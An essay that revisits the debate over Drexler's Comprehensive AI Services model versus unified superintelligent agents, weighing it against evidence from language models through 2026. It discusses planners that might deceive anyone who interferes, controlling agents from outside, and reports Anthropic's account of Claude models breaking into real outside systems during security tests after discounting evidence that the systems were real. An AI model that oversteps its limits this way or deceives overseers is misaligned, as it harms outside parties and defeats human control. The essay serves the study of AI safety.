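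Earlier in the same thread, Dai had argued that a plan can be dangerous even if the planner is bounded. A planner asked for a way to cure cancer might return a plan that causes human extinction and includes deceiving anyone who might interfere. Dai was imagining that a builder in a hurry had optimised the planner to write for machines and removed the step where a person could read and reject the plan. Shah answered that the dangerous subgoals would belong to the plan, not the service. He felt that this made them easier to find and fix, but he couldn't say why. He agreed with Dai that whether agents would be harder to build than services was an important crux, and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

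The safeguards Shah described protect only users who want them, so safety depends heavily on who can use a powerful planner. McCluskey first thought Drexler would consider Dai's system too dangerous to build, because "cure cancer" is too broad a goal to give to software. After rereading section 27, he concluded that Drexler intended senior leaders to have planners that could produce dangerously broad plans, and that these leaders would probably restrict other people's access. He suspected Drexler was being deliberately vague about how far safeguards would be built into the planners themselves.

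Drexler has since come close to conceding the point. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, his retrospective on the report, he says that dangerous superintelligent agents "could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably" in the world his model anticipates. If so, safety depends more on what the rest of the world has done beforehand than on whether anyone can build such agents.

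### Preparing for the first agent

Section 32 of Drexler's report describes that preparation. Before agents appear, people would use superintelligent services to design attacks and defences and test them against each other in simulations that favour the attackers. They would then deploy the best defences with more than enough resources, monitor what untrustworthy groups could physically do, and block any threats. Drexler argues that in a world prepared this way, superintelligence alone would not give an agent any of Bostrom's "superpowers", which require abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined.

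Drexler calls this "unopposed preparation", and Dai asked how there would be time for it. If services can build an agent, someone might use them to build one right away. Agents would then arrive at nearly the same time as the services that were supposed to help prepare for them.

Shah supposed Drexler would say that an agent could do little that services couldn't, so its builder would gain no decisive advantage. Dai pointed out that the world would then need no special defence against agents, because ordinary police and armies with AI services could deal with them as they would with humans using the same services. But if agents are much more capable than services, ambitious people have a strong motive to build one before the defences are ready. Shah himself expected unified agents to perform better. He thought that Drexler's later chapters were mostly responses to particular objections and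 that his core model was in the earlier ones.

Long-term planning might be one of the last abilities AI acquires, which would delay agents. Dai found this plausible but noted that Drexler had not argued for it. Late planning ability would also leave defenders to prepare without the superintelligent strategic advice that Drexler wants them to use.

*Drexler on AI Risk* points out that much also depends on relatively responsible organisations developing CAIS well before anyone else has equally powerful AI. McCluskey considered this plausible but among the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. He would have been more confident if powerful AI needed expensive hardware, but Drexler estimates that existing supercomputers have at least the raw computing power of a brain. A company like Google might be satisfied with the progress that services bring, while a poorly funded startup might take the risk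 of building an agent. One commenter on the review worried that if the United States made a breakthrough in computer hardware and kept it secret, it might be able to use superintelligent services against other countries without much fear of retaliation.

McCluskey still saw about a 50% chance that CAIS and a normal degree of vigilance would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI.

### What researchers should work on

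Ngo is least confident in his third claim, that technical researchers should focus on agents with unbounded goals even if a system of services comes first. He expects people to build such agents eventually, and he doesn't think we should rely on global coordination to prevent this, because coordination is difficult and humans are generally bad at it.

The rest of the argument is the earlier comparison, in which cutting a 50% risk by a tenth does more good than cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths. The larger risk in this example is ten times the smaller one, so work on the smaller risk does more good only if it cuts that risk by a fraction more than ten times as large. Ngo allows that this could happen if research on services were significantly more tractable.

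Shah objected that nobody was proposing to work on services in a world that already had more powerful agents. If services came first, it would be reasonable to make them safe and then use them to prevent agents or to control agents from outside, much as governments control most people now. Supervising an agent would be easier with strong AI services already available.

Ngo thought this unlikely to work, since it needed both powerful services and very good coordination. If the services turned out not to be very dangerous, people would probably conclude that the warnings about existential risk had been wrong. When asked for a probability, Shah said "maybe something like 5%" and called the number completely made up. He added that it was low mostly because he was unsure which kind of AI would come first, not because he thought every other case was hopeless.

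Ngo also argued that if agents are ten times as dangerous as services, they are the bigger threat as long as the chance of anyone ever building them is above 10%. If services carry a risk s, agents carry 10s, and the chance that someone builds them is q, the comparison is

q × 10s > s, which holds when q > 0.1.

Shah accepted the calculation but not its apparent implication. No risk can exceed 100%, so agents can be ten times as dangerous as services only if s is at most 10%. The comparison therefore assumes that services are fairly safe. If s were 20%, agents could be at most five times as dangerous, and q would have to be above 20%.

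Shah also thought that research on unlikely or poorly understood situations is often misguided, so the size of a danger alone doesn't justify working on it. He conceded that this counts against AI safety research in general, and expected most of it to prove useless for that reason. The calculation also covers only importance, not how many people already work on each case. By Shah's count, one person was working on CAIS and tens to hundreds were working on agents, so one could want more work on services without believing they were the most important case.

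Ngo changed the ending of his post after criticism from Wei Dai. The original ending favoured looking for ways to make bounded, modular systems more competitive and CAIS more likely. Dai objected that services which increase risk may only need to solve technical problems, while many that reduce it, such as judging how a new technology will affect society, seem to need high-level general reasoning. He argued that the dangerous services would therefore probably arrive first, and that a world of services could be quite unsafe and hard to make safer. Ngo called this a good point, said his last sentences had been "pretty shallowly-analysed", and withdrew them. *Comments on CAIS* now recommends only further research into bounded, modular systems, including how they might be more dangerous than the alternatives.

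## What AI systems since 2019 show

In 2023 Drexler compared his report, section by section, with the large language models that had appeared since. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general model could translate, summarise, converse, answer medical questions and write code. Companies still adapted such models to particular jobs with extra training and prompts, and Drexler concluded that general capabilities can support focused roles.

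Drexler had argued that a unified agent would only hide the complexity of many services in an opaque box. Language models suggested how such broad abilities could fit into one system, and he wrote that this undercut his argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He now thought that general agents might be easier to develop than people had supposed, and that somebody would probably build them. But he did not give up the economic case, because he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents were more valuable or safer than equally capable arrangements of task-focused ones. He attributed the appeal of unified agents partly to inertia and bragging rights.

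According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, the 2019 report left the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. Shah had instead read it as predicting poor returns to building systems that do every task, but not to building general components, which automated AI research would need anyway. A language model that a hospital adapts to write discharge letters is one such component. But without the adaptation, the same model can do thousands of other tasks. Whether it is a component or a general system now depends largely on how people use it.

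This may be why well-informed readers draw opposite conclusions from the same products. One commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* thought AI was already moving towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity, rather than millions of AIs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credited Drexler in Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) with having foreseen that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of services, rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. Clark is right that companies sell a collection of services, but they build those services from one huge system, as the commenter thought.

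### How developers built general models

In 2019 Ngo expected that the route to general intelligence would probably run through reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. The first general models came mostly from text. Developers trained a network to predict each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) from the words before it, adjusting its parameters to reduce

−Σ log P(next word | preceding words),

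a sum that is small when the network gives high probability to the words that people actually wrote. Since the text supplies the right answers, this is a form of supervised learning, though researchers usually call it "self-supervised" because nobody has to label the data.

Ngo had said he would withdraw his claim that researchers were biased towards agents if they came to take supervised learning as seriously as reinforcement learning. By the early 2020s the leading labs were devoting most of their computing power to supervised learning, so by his own test he should withdraw the claim. Researchers had switched to a method that worked better, much as Shah would have expected. Drexler found the change somewhat reassuring, because models could acquire broad knowledge of the world with little or no practice at acting in it.

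Shah's other remark, that supervised learning limits a system to human performance, has held up fairly well. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared several OpenAI models on Codeforces, a website that rates programmers by their contest results. GPT-4o was rated 808. The o1 model, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, was rated 1673, and its successor o3 was rated 2724, higher than 99.8% of the human competitors. The models got their general knowledge from learning to predict what people had written. They differed in more than their use of reinforcement learning, but the researchers attribute much of the gain to it.

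Ngo's emphasis on reinforcement learning therefore fits the second stage of training better than the first. Even in the second stage, the tasks were little like life in an unconstrained world. A programming problem, for example, is a bounded task of the kind Drexler described, because it ends when the program passes or fails its tests.

Ngo forecast that services would replace people in most difficult jobs before anyone built a single superhuman system. Neither has happened yet, so the forecast is still open. But the mechanism he proposed, in which deep learning takes over one profession after another without learning to reason in general ways, has not matched events well. Broadly capable models came early, and companies then used them to build services for many professions. This fits his argument about shared faculties better than it fits his forecast.

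By September 2021, Ngo had revised part of the forecast. In 2019 he had expected AI to spread through every industry before it could do fundamental research or pass Turing tests, in which a machine must be mistaken for a person in conversation. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he noted that systems much less general than people had thought necessary had solved several of AI's "grand challenges", such as chess. He therefore thought it plausible that AI would pass many versions of the Turing test while still far from general intelligence, and this forecast has proved more accurate.

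### General models and specialised pipelines

The same OpenAI paper contains a direct test of Ngo's claim that learned steps beat designed ones. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI gave o1 further training on programming and added a strategy designed by people. The resulting system, o1-ioi, treated each scored part of a problem separately and generated 10,000 candidate programs for it. It then grouped programs that behaved alike, ranked them, and submitted the most promising, up to the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. When the researchers later allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

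The later o3 model scored about 396 under the original limit, without the hand-designed strategy. During training it had learned, without anyone having to specify this step, to check its work on hard problems by writing a slow but simple program and comparing the results with those of its fast one.

This favours Ngo, though o3 was also a stronger model than o1, so the same strategy might have helped o3 too. The result also fits Shah's version of CAIS. In 2019 Shah predicted that more general architectures would fairly quickly supersede breakthroughs that relied on domain-specific tricks, and said CAIS had inspired this prediction more than the rival picture of a self-improving agent had.

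The evidence from protein design is more mixed. OpenAI's earlier work used a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, trained on proteins and information about their evolution and function. OpenAI reported in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that larger versions trained on more data improved predictably, as language models do. By November 2026, its general-purpose models could do some of this work through reasoning and code. OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that, in laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs bound to targets, according to UA.News (November 2026) in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*.

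But specialised models, doing what they were built to do, helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates, while a general model did the part that calls for judgement. We can't tell from the 11% which approach is better, because no specialised pipeline worked on the same targets. The result does show that a general model can now do much of a job that recently needed specialised AI. That is more than Drexler expected, though it doesn't fully vindicate Ngo.

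By then Drexler had made this division of labour central to his position. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025), he admitted that when he wrote his report he'd had "no idea" how strong and general language models could become. He argued that general models would increasingly direct specialised ones, making generalism itself a speciality. His example was Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model draws on 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Many of these parts are ordinary software, however, so one could equally describe Biomni as a single general agent with many tools.

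His economic argument starts from the cost of training. The computing required grows with the number of parameters N multiplied by the amount of training data, and developers get the best results by increasing the data in proportion to N. The cost C therefore grows as

C ∝ N × N = N².

The computing needed to train one model of 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models of 50 billion parameters each, or 10,000 of 5 billion. The smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters in total as the large one, and Drexler estimates that they would do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar.

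Yet the labs have kept building large general models. Drexler attributes this to the human effort that specialisation takes. The people who know cardiology work in hospitals, not AI companies, and somebody must choose the training data, judge the results and connect the models to each other. He expects AI to do more of this work. The calculation is also based on the assumption that all parameters hold different knowledge. Ten thousand specialist models would each have to learn grammar and elementary reasoning, unless they inherited them from a general model, as one would expect from Ngo's argument about shared faculties.

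### Teams of agents and single agents

Developers now often assign a task to several AI agents at once. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared such teams with single agents. They tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, including web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same, and varied the capability of the model and the way the agents worked together. In some teams the agents worked separately and the system pooled their results. In others they exchanged messages as equals, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both.

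The effect varied widely by task. A team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can look into different questions in parallel. This gain is relative, so it would raise a score of 35% to about 63%. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning game in which each step depends on the earlier ones. Teams whose agents exchanged messages as equals did 9.2% better on web browsing.

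Kim and colleagues' explanation is close to Ngo's account of writing his post. A single agent keeps everything it has learned in one continuous record. Agents in a team have to compress what they have learned into messages, which lose detail and use up part of the budget. If four agents share a single agent's budget, each has at most a quarter of it for thinking, and less after reading the others' messages. On a task that divides cleanly, the benefit of searching in parallel outweighs these losses.

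Ngo and Shah had agreed in 2019 that their dispute depended on how well tasks decompose. This experiment suggests they had found the right question, though it doesn't show that either man was right in general. The researchers could use measurable features of tasks and teams to pick the best arrangement in 87% of the cases they had held back for testing, although their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

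Another result favours unified systems as models improve. Once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45% of a task, adding agents tended to lower performance, because coordination problems outweighed the remaining room for improvement. Better models pass this threshold on more tasks. But people also give better models harder tasks, on which a single agent fails most of the time, so teams of agents may remain useful.

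When agents worked without checking one another, the system also amplified their mistakes 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator inspected the work before combining it. Drexler can take this as support for his proposers and critics. But the coordinator is also a modest version of Ngo's overseer service, and Drexler himself warned in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous AI resources while having few capabilities of its own.

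Adding agents also eventually increases the amount of text each one processes. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured this in agents building web applications. The text processed per agent fell at first, reached its minimum at about eight agents, and then rose, while the total kept growing. These figures don't measure the quality of the applications, but they suggest that a society of thousands of cooperating services would need careful organisation.

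These teams are often copies of one general model in different roles, an arrangement neither Drexler nor Ngo described. Such a team divides roles as Drexler wanted, and every member has the shared faculties Ngo expected. It is less of a safeguard than separate services would be. Drexler relied on differences between systems to prevent collusion, and thought further training and prompts could make copies of a language model diverse enough. But a critic that is a copy of the proposer may share its blind spots, even if the two don't collude.

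### How much people still do

Both sides expected people to hand over more of their work to AI systems. They disagreed about whether people would also hand over the decisions, and there is rather little recent evidence on that question, though there is a good deal about the work.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that on its largely software-based tasks the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. After t months, a horizon of h₀ would become

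h₀ × 2^(t/3.6),

or roughly ten times as long after a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

AI systems can now sustain work that would take a person several working days, which weakens one possible defence of Drexler's model, that long-term planning might arrive late. But they succeed at half of these tasks, so someone still has to find out which ones failed.

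In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported on its staff's use of agents. In October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

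If these tasks were typical of all research, the agents did their share instantly, and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go at most 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast, compared with 1.3 times in March. The remaining human work would then account for all of the delay, so by Gwern's argument about waiting for humans, a company in a hurry would want to remove it. In OpenAI's figures, however, researchers still chose and assigned the tasks, and the agents worked without them for only an afternoon at a time.

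In 2025 Anthropic tried something closer to Ngo's chief executive when it let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. The model found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work. It lost money, partly because customers could talk it into giving discounts. Anthropic thought that better prompts and business tools would fix many of the mistakes, and that AI middle managers were plausibly coming soon.

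Models have improved so much since then that we can infer little from the losses about what one could do today. But the model had an instruction similar to the one in Ngo's example, and it lost money by behaving like an obliging shop assistant, so telling a general model to pursue profit did not by itself produce a profit maximiser.

### Bounded assignments and open-ended goals

By January 2026, Drexler thought events had supported his view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he wrote that systems with many components had become dominant, and that what companies called "agentic" workflows organised task-focused behaviour rather than the pursuit of goals by autonomous systems. He still held that open-ended goals come from particular design choices rather than from intelligence itself, because developers select models for doing tasks well, not for surviving.

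The results on task length and programming are evidence of generality, so they don't contradict him. A model may be able to do almost any day-long task without having goals that extend beyond that day. To test his claim, we need to look at cases where powerful systems were given limited assignments and check whether they stayed within the limits.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they did.

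Drexler could fairly answer that the bounds failed before the models did, since a mistaken connection to the internet removed the limit in space that he had asked for. But he had also called such limits natural for AI services, and in these tests a company with every reason to be careful failed to maintain them. The models did not restrain themselves when the limits were gone. A weaker system would have done less damage with the same connection. The incidents therefore support the first half of Ngo's dilemma, that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually.

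The four known incidents give much less support to Ngo's prediction of open-ended goals. Each model was trying too hard to complete its assigned test, and a system with plans beyond the test would have had a reason to hide what it was doing. The incidents can't rule out such plans in other systems, particularly since a system that successfully hid its plans would not be among the known cases.

*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* gives an argument that the two kinds of evidence are harder to separate than this. It argues that a system able to complete long tasks will tend to behave as though it wants things, since it has to keep steering towards a result when obstacles appear. In the discussion, one reader objected that a person can plan the destruction of the world without wanting it. The reply was that this changes the question from whether a system can do something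 without wanting that particular outcome to whether it can do so without wanting anything at all.

Drexler can grant that a capable system wants to finish its task, since this is compatible with a bounded goal. But wanting to finish may be enough to cause harm if the model treats a rule, or evidence that a target is real, as just another obstacle. The same discussion includes a concession to Drexler that language models do not seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or the surrounding software tries to give them some.

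People can write such prompts. In his 2023 reassessment, Drexler called the arrival of language models "far from reassuring" on this point, because a model that can imitate many human characters could readily try to act out the worst kind of agent if asked. He expected the main threat to come from irresponsible, malicious or power-hungry people. Someone who wanted a money-maximiser in 2019 would have had to design and train one, but can now start by describing it to a general model.
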